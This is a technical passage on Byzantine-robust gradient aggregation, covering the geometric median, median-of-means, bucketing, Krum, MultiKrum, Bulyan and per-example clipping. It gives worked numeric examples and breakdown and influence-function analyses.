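Suppose that all n − f honest gradients lie within a distance r of some point c, and that m is farther away than that, at a distance D. Seen from m, every honest gradient lies in nearly the same direction as c. The part of each honest pull that points towards c is at least √(1 − r²/D²). The f corrupted workers can resist with a total force of at most f, so the pulls can only cancel if (n − f)√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ f. Solving for D gives

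D ≤ r (1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε)

The bound is 1.03r when a fifth of the workers are corrupted and 1.34r when two fifths are. It is finite whenever the corrupted fraction ε is below ½, so the breakdown point is ½. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) argues that, for an even number of inputs, the published finite-sample breakdown point can be too low by one input.

One honest gradient far from the rest would make r large. A bound from *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) avoids this by using average distances. Let H be the total distance of the honest gradients from their mean, and now let D be the distance of m from that mean. Moving from the honest mean to m reduces the distance to each corrupted gradient by at most D, and so reduces the total distance to them by at most fD. Since m minimizes the total distance to all the gradients, its total distance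 to the honest ones is at most H + fD. By the triangle inequality, this total is also at least (n − f)D − H. Therefore D ≤ 2H/(n − 2f), which is 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the average distance of the honest gradients from their mean.

Because the proof needs only the triangle inequality, it also holds for other norms. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies it to Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's update as a matrix and measures its size with a matrix norm. The factor is 8/3 when a fifth of the workers are corrupted. The experiments use an approximate geometric median based on Euclidean distance, and the paper doesn't claim the guarantee for that version.

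The factor is still 2 when no workers are corrupted, so the bound allows twice a typical worker's error however many workers there are, whereas the error of a plain average shrinks as workers are added. The efficiency figures above show that the geometric median can do much better than this bound, but several results below rest on this kind of argument and have the same weakness.

### Computing it by reweighting

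The estimating equation has no solution in closed form, but we can rearrange it as

m = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/‖gᵢ − m‖

Weiszfeld's algorithm starts from a guess, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. In the earlier example with five honest workers near 1 and two corrupted workers at 100, the plain average is 29.3. With that as the first guess, successive passes give 14.7, 7.0, 3.5 and 2.0, approaching the median of 1.1.

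If the guess lands on one of the gradients, computing that gradient's weight requires dividing by zero. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replace the distance with a small number ν whenever it falls below ν. They used ν = 10⁻⁶ and found that three to five passes gave a good solution. Each pass is a weighted average, so devices can run it through an existing cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums to the server. Three passes triple the communication. The method also assumes that even corrupted devices compute their own weights correctly.

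In their experiments the devices sent updated parameters instead of gradients. When some devices had altered data, the geometric median helped a linear model that recognised handwritten characters, but it made little difference for two neural networks. When the corrupted devices chose their updates to reverse the average, plain averaging diverged in nearly every setting, while the geometric median converged.

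Stopping the iteration early can undo the robustness. If the two corrupted workers send a million instead of 100, three passes starting from the plain average give about 25,000. Each pass shrinks the error by a limited factor, so after any fixed number of passes the result still grows in proportion to the corrupted values. Starting from the coordinate-wise median prevents this. Chen and colleagues avoid the same problem by discarding very long vectors before computing an approximate geometric median.

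### Median-of-means and heavy tails

Median-of-means splits n inputs into k groups of equal size, averages each group and takes a median of the k averages. It equals the mean when k = 1 and the median when k = n. The method goes back to Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983. With several parameters, the final median can be coordinate-wise or geometric. Minsker developed the geometric version in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013).

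Grouping also helps when the inputs are uncorrupted but heavy-tailed. If they have standard deviation σ, then by Chebyshev's inequality the average of a group of n/k inputs is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least ¾. The median can miss by more than this only if at least half of the group averages do. Since the groups are independent, the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8) by Hoeffding's inequality. *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) gives the same argument with different constants.

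For 10,000 inputs, median-of-means with 111 groups of 90 has an error below 0.21σ, except with a probability of less than one in a million. The plain average can be off by 10σ with about that probability, for example when each input has a one in ten billion chance of being 100,000σ from the mean and otherwise equals the mean.

Median-of-means helps by avoiding rare, very large errors. If the only goal is to minimize the expected Euclidean error of a coordinate-wise median-of-means, the formula in *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓₚ Norms* (2026) sets the number of groups, k, to one, which gives the plain average. Too many groups can bring back the median's error on skewed data. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that k can safely grow up to a constant times √n if the third moment is finite.

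### Median-of-means and corrupted workers

Now suppose the inputs are the gradients of 20 workers, three of them corrupted. A group average is a mean, so a single corrupted worker can set it to anything. If the server randomly forms five groups of four, the three corrupted workers end up in three different groups with probability (16/19) × (12/18), or about 56%. They then control three of the five averages, and therefore the median. With ten groups of two, they can corrupt at most three of the ten averages, so the median stays within the range of the averages from the uncorrupted groups.

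In general, the attacker needs to corrupt half the groups, so the breakdown point is ⌈k/2⌉/n, or about k/(2n). The last column of the table gives the maximum bias for a single parameter with Gaussian gradients, using the median's formula from the previous section. These values are for many workers, with 15% of them corrupted and spread across as many groups as possible.

| Groups of 20 workers | Workers per group | Corrupted workers needed to break it | Breakdown point | Maximum bias, 15% corrupted |
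|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15% | infinite |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 0.40σ |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.22σ |

These are worst cases. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) notes that k/2 corrupted inputs are needed to break the estimate but may not be enough, since several of them may share a group. *K-bMOM* (2020) shows that the server can raise the breakdown point by drawing many groups with replacement. A group of s random draws contains no corrupted input with probability (1 − ε)ˢ, so most groups are clean when ε is below 1 − 2^(−1/s). For groups of four, this limit is 15.9%, versus 12.5% for separate groups when there are many inputs.

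Grouping also reduces accuracy even when too few workers are corrupted to break the estimator. Averaging s workers per group divides the spread by √s, but the corrupted share of the groups can be s times that of the workers. For small ε, the median's bias is proportional to the spread times the corrupted share, so grouping can increase the bias by a factor of √s.

Averaging gradients within groups of workers before taking the median reduces skewness. In the earlier classifier example, the median had the wrong sign with 50 examples per worker. If the server first averages groups of 20 workers, each average covers 1,000 examples and the median of these averages has the right sign. But the method then tolerates only 2.5% corrupted workers.

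### Chen, Su and Xu's guarantee

If n workers each average b examples, the median of their averages is already a median-of-means, with nb examples in n groups. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) analyses gradient descent with a geometric median in this way. It suggests giving workers with noisier data larger batches, so that all the honest workers' averages have similar variance. Grouping the workers merges these n groups into larger ones.

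Chen and colleagues combine the geometric median with median-of-means. Each of the n workers holds b fixed examples, and the server assigns the workers to k groups before training. In every round, the server takes the geometric median of the groups' average gradients. The attacker may control a different set of up to f workers in each round, and the server is given f. For strongly convex losses and gradients with exponential tails, the distance from the best parameters shrinks geometrically until it is of order √(kd/(nb)), where d is the number of parameters.

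The proof requires k to exceed 2f by some fixed proportion. Setting k to 2.5f, for example, gives an error of order √d·√ε/√b. If no worker is corrupted, k can be 1, and the error is √(d/(nb)), the usual rate for an average. For a fixed number of parameters, Yin and colleagues summarise the guarantee as

√ε/√b + 1/√(nb)

The corresponding rate for the trimmed mean replaces √ε/√b with ε/√b. When 1% of the workers are corrupted, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large as ε.

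The difference arises because the proof shows only that the geometric median is close to the true gradient, up to a constant factor, when more than half of the group averages are. This means the median is about as accurate as one group average, but it doesn't show that combining k of them improves accuracy. The bound is therefore best with few, large groups, while protection against f corrupted workers requires more than 2f groups. If every worker were its own group, the bound would be of order 1/√b for fixed d, which is the accuracy of a single worker.

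Chen and colleagues suspected that this trade-off might be an artefact of their proof. They were partly right, because Yin and colleagues' finer analysis of the ungrouped coordinate-wise median gives a corruption term proportional to ε. But using so few groups does increase the bias. With 1,000 workers, ten of them corrupted, and Gaussian gradients for a single parameter, the median of all 1,000 gradients has a maximum bias of about 0.013σ. If the workers are split into 25 groups of 40, up to ten of the 25 averages are corrupted, and the bias can reach about 0.15σ.

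The theorem also requires each group to hold more examples than the model has parameters. This condition is weaker than requiring the same of each worker, but large networks trained on small data sets still don't meet it.

### Random bucketing

If the groups are fixed, an attacker can choose its workers so that each one spoils a different group in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shuffles the workers at random before each aggregation, splits their gradients into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to any existing aggregation rule. The paper proposes this mainly for workers with different data, but the procedure is the same when the data are alike.

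They prove that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between two honest inputs by s and multiplies the corrupted share by at most s. They choose the largest whole number s that keeps this share within what the rule tolerates. For a geometric median with three of 20 workers corrupted, s is three, so the server has seven averages, of which at most three are corrupted.

If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest gradients, the expected squared error of the geometric median after bucketing is at most a constant times ερ², so the error is of order √ε·ρ. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound on the squared error has an extra factor of d.

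No rule can improve on a rate of √ε if we know only the variance of the honest gradients. An honest distribution with standard deviation σ can have a share ε of its values about σ/√ε away from the rest, which moves its mean by about σ√ε. Corrupted workers can send the same values, and the server cannot tell whether to count them. The trimmed mean achieves a rate of ε only because its theorem assumes exponential tails, which rule out such distributions.

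Bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing may not reduce the spread in some rounds. If half of the honest workers send −1 and half send 1, a shuffle can pair only workers that sent the same value, which leaves the bucket averages at −1 and 1. Corrupted workers can do the most damage in those rounds.

### Medians of the score

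Median-of-means can also replace the average over examples on a single machine. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the examples into groups, averages the score function within each group, and takes the median of these averages in each coordinate. The paper studies regression problems where only a few of the d coefficients are non-zero. After each step, the algorithm keeps the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

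For linear regression, the score of an example with input x is

x xᵀ(θ − θ*) − (noise)·x

where θ* is the vector of true coefficients. Far from the solution, the first term dominates. It contains products of inputs, so an extreme input has an especially large effect. Near the solution that term fades, and the noise term limits the accuracy. The method accordingly uses more groups in an early phase, where it only has to get close to θ*, and fewer groups in a later phase, where it takes a fresh batch of examples for each step. In logistic regression the input is multiplied by a bounded number instead, so the products cause no such difficulty and the method needs weaker assumptions about the inputs.

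The guarantees cover heavy-tailed data but not arbitrary corruption. A coordinate-wise median is adequate here because each step needs accurate values for only a small set of coordinates. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it is the best way to estimate a full d-dimensional gradient.

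## Krum and MultiKrum

Krum also compares whole gradients by distance, but it always returns one of the n gradients the workers sent. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.

The simplest rule of this kind returns the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That is always the gradient closest to the plain average, so two corrupted workers can defeat the rule. If two of our seven workers are corrupted and send 100 and 17.5, the average of all seven values is 17.5, and the rule returns it. A safer rule searches every group of n − f gradients for the most compact one, but with 20 corrupted workers among 100 there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to search. Krum combines the two ideas by measuring each gradient's distance to its nearest neighbours only.

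### Scoring the gradients

For each gradient gᵢ, the server computes the distance to every other gradient and adds up the squares of the n − f − 2 smallest:

s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

Krum returns the gradient with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the worker with the smallest identifier. Computing the distances takes on the order of n²·d operations, and sorting them adds n²·log n. For n = 100 workers and d = 10⁹ parameters, Krum computes 4,950 distances using about 5 × 10¹² multiplications, whereas a plain average needs about 10¹¹ additions.

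With seven workers, two of them corrupted, each gradient has three neighbours.

| Gradient | Score with the corrupted pair at 100 | Score with the corrupted pair at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 (honest) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Each corrupted gradient | about 19,500 | 0.01 |

When the corrupted workers send 100, three honest values in the middle tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns one of them. When they send 1.2, Krum returns 1.2, because the three copies of 1.2 are at distance zero from one another and add nothing to each other's scores. The shift is 0.2, twice the largest shift that two corrupted workers can cause in the median.

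They can do still better by sending different values. If one sends 1.29 and the other 1.395, the score is 0.0552 for 1.29 and 0.0561 for the best honest gradient, so Krum returns 1.29, which is outside the range of the honest values. Krum cannot select 1.395, but that gradient gives 1.29 a close neighbour on the side away from the honest values.

Results this close depend on the exact number of neighbours. *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines Krum with n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original definition. With four neighbours and the corrupted pair at 1.2, 1.1 has the lowest score.

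### Why a corrupted winner has to be close

Krum selects a corrupted gradient only if its score is no higher than any honest gradient's, and Blanchard and colleagues bound the honest scores. Of the n − 1 other gradients, an honest gradient has n − f − 2 as neighbours and excludes f + 1. At most f workers are corrupted, so at least one of the excluded gradients is honest. Every neighbour, corrupted or not, is at least as close as that excluded honest gradient. If no two honest gradients are more than δ apart, an honest score is therefore at most (n − f − 2)δ².

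A corrupted gradient has at most f − 1 corrupted neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest. If it wins, the nearest of them is within a distance of

δ √((n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1))

which is 1.22δ for seven workers with two corrupted. However far away the losing corrupted gradients are, they do not affect this bound.

The original theorem requires n > 2f + 2, so at most 48 of 100 workers can be corrupted. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this requirement was necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning* proves that Krum with the extra neighbour has a finite robustness coefficient whenever f is below n/2.

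### The original resilience condition

Blanchard and colleagues did not ask how close the output is to the honest average. They asked for enough accuracy to keep training moving downhill. Let μ be the true gradient and F the output of the rule. They call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of less than 90°, if it meets two requirements whatever the f corrupted workers send:

1. ⟨E[F], μ⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖μ‖² > 0
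2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a fixed combination of the corresponding moments of an honest gradient.

The first requirement concerns the average direction of the step. If E[F] lies within a distance r < ‖μ‖ of μ, the angle between the two vectors has sine at most r/‖μ‖, and a small step along −E[F] lowers the loss. The second requirement prevents occasional huge outputs from moving the parameters far away.

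For Krum, let the honest gradients be independent, with mean μ and E‖g − μ‖² = dσ², so that σ is the typical noise in one parameter. Krum meets both requirements if n > 2f + 2 and

η·√d·σ < ‖μ‖, where η² = 2·(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)]/(n − 2f − 2))

Since √d·σ is the typical length of one honest worker's noise, the true gradient has to be more than η times that length. For seven workers with two corrupted, η is 7.35. The honest values in our example have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.141. Since 7.35 × 0.141 is about 1.04, even this low-noise example narrowly fails the condition.

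With 100 workers and f = 20, η is 36. If one worker's noise is currently as long as the gradient, each worker would need about 1,300 times as many examples to satisfy the condition. Adding workers makes the condition stricter, because η grows in proportion to n when the corrupted share is fixed. Even with f = 0, η is 14 for 100 workers. Much of η's size comes from the proof, which adds up the possible errors of every worker that Krum might select. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a smaller η would be enough.

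A more basic problem is that μ shrinks as training approaches a minimum, while the noise in a worker's gradient usually does not. The formal convergence theorem assumes that the condition holds everywhere, which would require the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the result more modestly, as convergence to a region where ‖μ‖ ≤ η·√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". The theorem guarantees nothing inside that region, which may be large when η = 36.

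Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues argue in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) that practical training often violates this assumption and that robust methods then fail under attack. In their method, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds, which reduces the noise. They prove that a variant of Krum converges if the noise has bounded variance, even if it does not vanish.

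### Does Krum have an influence function?

With a finite number of workers, Krum has no useful derivative. Slightly moving a gradient that wasn't selected usually doesn't change the output, but at a tie, an arbitrarily small movement can change which gradient Krum selects.

Suppose the corrupted pair sends 100. Krum returns 1.0 if the honest worker at 0.9 sends 0.899 instead, and 1.1 if it sends 0.901. A change of 0.002 in one honest gradient therefore moves the output by 0.1, and the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the input change shrinks around the tie. The distance bound shows that one input has a limited effect on the output, but that effect is not continuous.

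MultiKrum averages the m lowest-scoring gradients, and its output also jumps. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* proves that when two gradients a distance Δ apart swap places at a tie, the average moves by Δ/m, however small the change that caused the swap. This is a problem when several servers compute the aggregate separately and must agree on it, because a small difference in their inputs does not guarantee a small difference in their outputs. Two servers whose scores differ in the last digit, perhaps because they added the same numbers in a different order, can select different gradients and produce visibly different models.

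With a single parameter and a very large number of workers, an ordinary influence function can reappear. Krum minimises a sum of the smallest squared distances. If the minimum could be at any point, this would be essentially least trimmed squares, an estimator that Peter Rousseeuw proposed in the 1980s. When there are many honest values near the centre, restricting the choice to those values makes little difference. For Gaussian gradients with a fifth of the distances left out, the influence function is

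IF(x) = (x − μ)/0.35 if x is within 1.28σ of μ, and 0 otherwise

An extreme value therefore has no influence, while a value just inside the cut has more influence than any value has on the median. The gross-error sensitivity is about 3.7σ, compared with 1.25σ for the median. The influence function thus shows, like the example with seven workers, that moderate values do more damage than extreme ones.

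This limit has little relevance to neural networks. With a million parameters, the noise in every honest gradient has length close to 1,000σ, so no realistic number of workers would produce a gradient near the mean.

### The cost of keeping one gradient

For the same reason, Krum wastes most of the information in the honest workers' gradients when d is large. Its output is about as noisy as one worker's gradient even if no worker is corrupted, while averaging 80 honest gradients would reduce the typical error about ninefold. With a single parameter the loss is smaller because Krum can pick a value near the centre, and the formula above gives an efficiency of about 35%.

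The bounds that Farhadkhani and colleagues derive show a similar gap. When very few workers are corrupted, the bound on the remaining gradient after T rounds is proportional to σ/√(nT) for the trimmed mean and to σ√n/√T for their variant of Krum, so adding workers lowers the trimmed mean's bound but raises Krum's. They attribute the difference to the trimmed mean's use of averaging, which Krum lacks. But these are only upper bounds, and the geometric median, whose efficiency approaches 100% in high dimensions, has the same bound as Krum.

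Krum's output can also be far from the honest mean when honest workers disagree. In a construction from *Byzantine Machine Learning*, slightly more than half of the workers send 0 and the rest send 1. If all the workers are honest and 51 send 0 while 49 send 1, the mean is 0.49, but Krum returns 0, as would the median. So Krum's squared error can be about as large as the variance of the honest gradients, however few workers are corrupted.

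### MultiKrum

Blanchard and colleagues suggested averaging m gradients, selected by running Krum, removing the winner from the list, and repeating until there are m. This requires n − m > 2f + 2 and multiplies the computation by m. They also mentioned a faster method, which computes the scores once and takes the m gradients with the lowest scores, but they had no proof for it. The name MultiKrum now usually refers to the faster method.

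If the two corrupted workers among the seven both send 100, MultiKrum with m = 3 averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and returns exactly 1.0. If they both send 1.2, the three copies of 1.2 have the lowest scores, so the average is still 1.2. With m = 5, the average also includes 1.1 and either 0.9 or 1.0, which tie for last place, so the result is 1.12 or 1.14. A larger m dilutes the corrupted gradients that are selected. But m should not exceed n − f, because the average would then have to include a corrupted gradient even when all of them are obvious.

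El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019), in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, analyse MultiKrum with m = n − f − 2 and find that it trains about m/n times as fast as plain averaging when no worker is corrupted. For 1,000 workers and f = 10, that is 98.8% of the speed, whereas Krum updates the model with only one worker's gradient per round.

They also try to prove that MultiKrum satisfies the original resilience condition. They reason that the m selected gradients all lie in a cone around the true gradient, so their average does too. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that the worst of the m selected gradients scores no higher than any honest gradient, and an honest gradient that was itself selected may score lower. *Byzantine Machine Learning* says that no guarantee for MultiKrum existed before its own. It proves that MultiKrum has a finite robustness coefficient for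 every m up to n − f, provided f is below n/2, and its upper bound on that coefficient is smallest at m = n − f.

Practitioners had adopted MultiKrum before there was a proof. The same paper cites several experimental comparisons, including those of Blanchard and colleagues, in which MultiKrum learned faster than Krum and resisted attacks better. Some later studies test only MultiKrum. Flower, a software library for federated learning, implements both rules in a single function (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*), which performs Krum when the server is set to select one update.

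### One bad coordinate

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that convergence is not enough when a model has many parameters. Krum limits the total distance between the gradient it selects and the honest ones, but not how that distance is divided among the coordinates. Small differences between honest gradients in each coordinate add up to a large distance when there are many coordinates, and an attacker can put all of that distance into one coordinate.

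Suppose the honest noise has standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2dσ², while the squared distance from each to the honest mean is about dσ². A corrupted worker that knows the honest gradients can send their mean with Δ added to one coordinate. Its squared distance to each honest gradient is about dσ² + Δ², which is no more than the typical squared distance between honest gradients if Δ is at most √d·σ. With a million parameters, the attacker can shift that coordinate by 1,000 times the standard deviation of its honest noise.

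Workers can raise this limit further by cooperating. If 20 of 100 workers send the same vector, each has 19 neighbours at distance zero, and Δ can reach about 1,280σ. If MultiKrum with m = 80 selected all 20 copies, they would shift its output by about a quarter of Δ.

A lone attacker's shift is at most as long as the noise in an honest gradient, and even a shift of 1,280σ is only about 1.3 times as long. But honest noise changes direction from round to round and largely cancels, while the attacker can push the same parameter in the same direction every time. Neural networks have many regions where the gradient is small, and some correspond to much worse models than others. A theorem that guarantees only a small gradient therefore doesn't rule out an attacker steering training towards one of the worse models.

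An attacker can do damage without finding the most harmful vector that Krum would accept. The vector described above takes little more work to compute than an average, and later attacks caused large losses of accuracy with vectors that were similarly easy to compute. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui suggest that Krum may still suffice against attackers with ordinary resources, but their estimate of about 10²⁰ operations per round, for 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, applies to finding the most harmful vector.

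### Bulyan

The 2018 paper's remedy is Bulyan, which adds a check on each coordinate. As *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes it, the server first runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 gradients. For each coordinate, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to that median. If 20 of 100 workers may be corrupted, the server selects 58 gradients and averages 18 values in each coordinate.

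A gradient with one extreme coordinate may pass the first step, but the second step discards the extreme value. At most f of the collected gradients are corrupted, so enough honest values always lie on both sides of the median to fill the average. A corrupted value can enter only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the resulting property strong Byzantine resilience, which requires each coordinate of the output to be within order 1/√d of some honest gradient's value. If the total disagreement among honest gradients stays fixed as d grows, this distance is about the size of their disagreement in one coordinate.

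The second step works only if honest values outnumber corrupted ones among those collected. That requires n − 2f − 2 to be at least 2f + 1, or n ≥ 4f + 3. Bulyan can therefore tolerate at most one corrupted worker among seven, or 24 among 100, half as many as Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same noise condition as Krum, with the same η, so the coordinate check doesn't help when the noise is large compared with the gradient.

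El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui replace the repeated runs of Krum with one run of MultiKrum, then average the m − 2f values nearest the median in each coordinate. With 100 workers and f = 20, this uses 38 values per coordinate instead of 18, and the running time stays linear in d. In both versions, the second step makes the result depend on the choice of axes, which selection by distance alone avoids. Both therefore carry the same risk as the coordinate-wise median for parameters that concern only a few workers.

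## Per-example gradient clipping as a bounded score function

Medians, trimmed means and Krum all work by comparing gradients with one another. Per-example clipping treats each gradient on its own. For a threshold C, the clipping operator is

clip_C(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Per-example clipping shortens each example's gradient to length C if it is longer than that, keeping its direction, and leaves other gradients unchanged. With C = 1, (30, 40) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change. The learner then averages the clipped gradients. The scaling depends only on each gradient's length, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

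Per-example clipping works when the learner computes the gradients itself, but a corrupted worker could skip it. An average of clipped gradients is never longer than the clipping threshold C, so the server can also clip each worker's vector at C. This leaves honest workers' vectors unchanged and limits a corrupted worker to the influence of one full batch of bad examples.

### Clipping the batch average is different

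Most neural-network training clips the average gradient of a batch, mainly to prevent occasional huge steps. This limits the length of the step, but one example can still determine its direction. Suppose nine examples have gradient (1, 0), a tenth has (0, 1000), and the clipping threshold C is 1. The batch average is (0.9, 100), which clipping shortens to about (0.009, 1). Clipping each example's gradient before averaging gives (0.9, 0.1).

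If the tenth gradient changes to (0, −1000), the clipped batch average almost reverses, while the average of the clipped gradients becomes (0.9, −0.1). In general, changing one example in a batch of b moves the average of clipped gradients by at most 2C/b, but it can move the clipped batch average by up to 2C, however large the batch is.

An intermediate version is possible when a batch is too big for memory and the learner processes it in pieces. The usual advice is to add up the gradients from all the pieces and clip once at the end. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, instead clipped each piece's gradient while training a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, using 64 pieces of eight text sequences. This slightly lowered the final validation loss at all three learning rates they tried, for example from 3.3495 to 3.3405. They did not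 add any corrupted data. A bad sequence can still dominate the gradient of its own piece, but that piece contributes at most C/64 to the average.

### Where training settles

Let the training set consist of N examples z₁, …, z_N, and let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss on example z. Gradient descent with per-example clipping stops moving only where

clip_C(∇ℓ(θ; z₁)) + … + clip_C(∇ℓ(θ; z_N)) = 0

This is an estimating equation of the kind introduced in the first section, with the clipped gradient as its bounded score function. Statisticians call the solution of such an equation an M-estimator.

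Training on random batches leaves the equation unchanged, because the expected average of the clipped gradients in a batch equals their average over the whole training set. With a constant step size, the parameters keep fluctuating around the solution, but averaging them over many steps removes most of the fluctuation. *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging* (Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for unclipped descent on a quadratic loss, this average differs from the exact minimiser on the same data only by a term that depends on the start and end of the run. This term is divided by the number of steps, so it is small in a long run.

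Clipping the batch average gives no such equation. The expected step and the point where training settles then both depend on the batch size. For the same reason, no simple change to the loss function can reproduce batch clipping, as Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) note in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*

The simplest model estimates a mean. Its loss is ½‖θ − z‖², its gradient is θ − z, and clipping at C caps each example's deviation from the current estimate. With one parameter, this is Huber's estimator of location. A very large C gives the mean. As C goes to zero, all the clipped gradients have the same norm, which gives the geometric median. For the seven values from the earlier sections, with the corrupted pair at 100, the solution is 1.4 for C = 1 and 1.1, the same as the median, for C = 0.1. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (Mathieu,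 2021) studies the version with many parameters and gives its breakdown point as one half.

### How far one example can move the solution

Let θ* be the solution when all the data are honest, and move a small share ε of the data to a point x. The new solution θ_ε satisfies

(1 − ε)·E[clip_C(∇ℓ(θ_ε; z))] + ε·clip_C(∇ℓ(θ_ε; x)) = 0

where the expectation is over honest examples z. That expectation is zero at θ*, so near θ* it is approximately M(θ_ε − θ*), where M is the derivative of the expected clipped gradient with respect to θ. Solving for θ_ε − θ*, dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives

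IF(x) = −M⁻¹ clip_C(∇ℓ(θ*; x))

The clipped gradient is never longer than C, so the gross-error sensitivity is at most C‖M⁻¹‖, where ‖M⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which M⁻¹ can stretch a vector.

Halving C does not halve this bound, because clipping more of the honest gradients also makes M smaller. When estimating a mean with one parameter, M is the fraction of honest values that lie within C of the estimate. For Gaussian data the sensitivity never falls below that of the median:

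| Threshold C | Honest examples clipped | Gross-error sensitivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 5% | 2.10σ | 99% |
| σ | 32% | 1.46σ | 90% |
| 0.5σ | 62% | 1.31σ | 79% |
| close to 0 | nearly all | 1.25σ | 64% |

A flat loss is a bigger problem, because the same bad data shifts a parameter further when the curvature is low. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one parameter and 0.001 along another, the clipping threshold C is 1, and almost no honest gradients are long enough to clip. Then M⁻¹ multiplies a clipped gradient by 1 along the first parameter and by 1,000 along the second. If a thousandth of the data is bad and its clipped gradients point along the second parameter, that parameter shifts by about 1. If they pointed along the first parameter instead, it would shift by only about 0.001.

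The larger shift raises the average loss on the honest training data by only about 0.0005, because the loss is nearly flat in that direction. But the loss on other inputs may depend strongly on the second parameter, for example if that parameter mainly affects a kind of input that is rare in training. Large neural networks usually have many directions in which the training loss hardly changes. If the loss is exactly flat in some of them, M has no inverse and the bound is infinite, even though no example's clipped gradient exceeds C.

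### Linear regression

In linear regression with input x, output y and residual r = y − xᵀθ, the gradient of the squared loss ½r² is −r·x. Its length is |r|·‖x‖, and clipping it gives

clip_C(−r·x) = −x · sign(r) · min(|r|, C/‖x‖)

This clipped gradient is exactly the gradient of a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold B. Here B = C/‖x‖, so the threshold depends on the example. In *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) credit the connection to Song, Thakkar and Thakurta (2020), who proved that clipping corresponds to a modified convex loss for all generalised linear models.

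The ordinary Huber loss uses the same threshold B for all examples. Its gradient has length min(|r|, B)·‖x‖, which grows without limit as ‖x‖ grows, so an example with an extreme input still has unbounded influence. Zhou and colleagues object to Huber-type losses for this reason. Clipping limits the product of the residual and the input, so neither can make the gradient longer than C.

A single bad example can make the difference large. Suppose we fit a model with one coefficient to 100 clean examples with x = 1 or −1 and y = x, so the correct slope is 1. We then add one example with x = 1,000 and y = 0.

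| Method | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.0001 |
| Huber loss with B = 1 | 0.0001 |
| Per-example clipping with C = 1 | 0.99 |

Under the Huber loss with B = 1, the bad example's gradient can still reach a magnitude of 1,000, while the honest examples' gradients sum to at most 100. The slope therefore falls until the bad example's residual is about 0.1, well inside the quadratic part of the loss, so the fitted slope is the same as for least squares. With clipping, the bad example's gradient has magnitude 1, and the honest examples balance it at a slope of 0.99.

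Clipping also limits the influence of uncorrupted examples with extreme inputs, which are valuable because they pin down the slope very precisely. Other methods can reduce their influence more. Brown and colleagues compare clipping with a method that multiplies a fixed-threshold Huber loss by min(1, 2/‖x‖²). That method removes 98% of the weight of an example whose input has length 10, even if the model fits it almost perfectly. Clipping leaves the same example's gradient unchanged as long as the residual is at most C/10.

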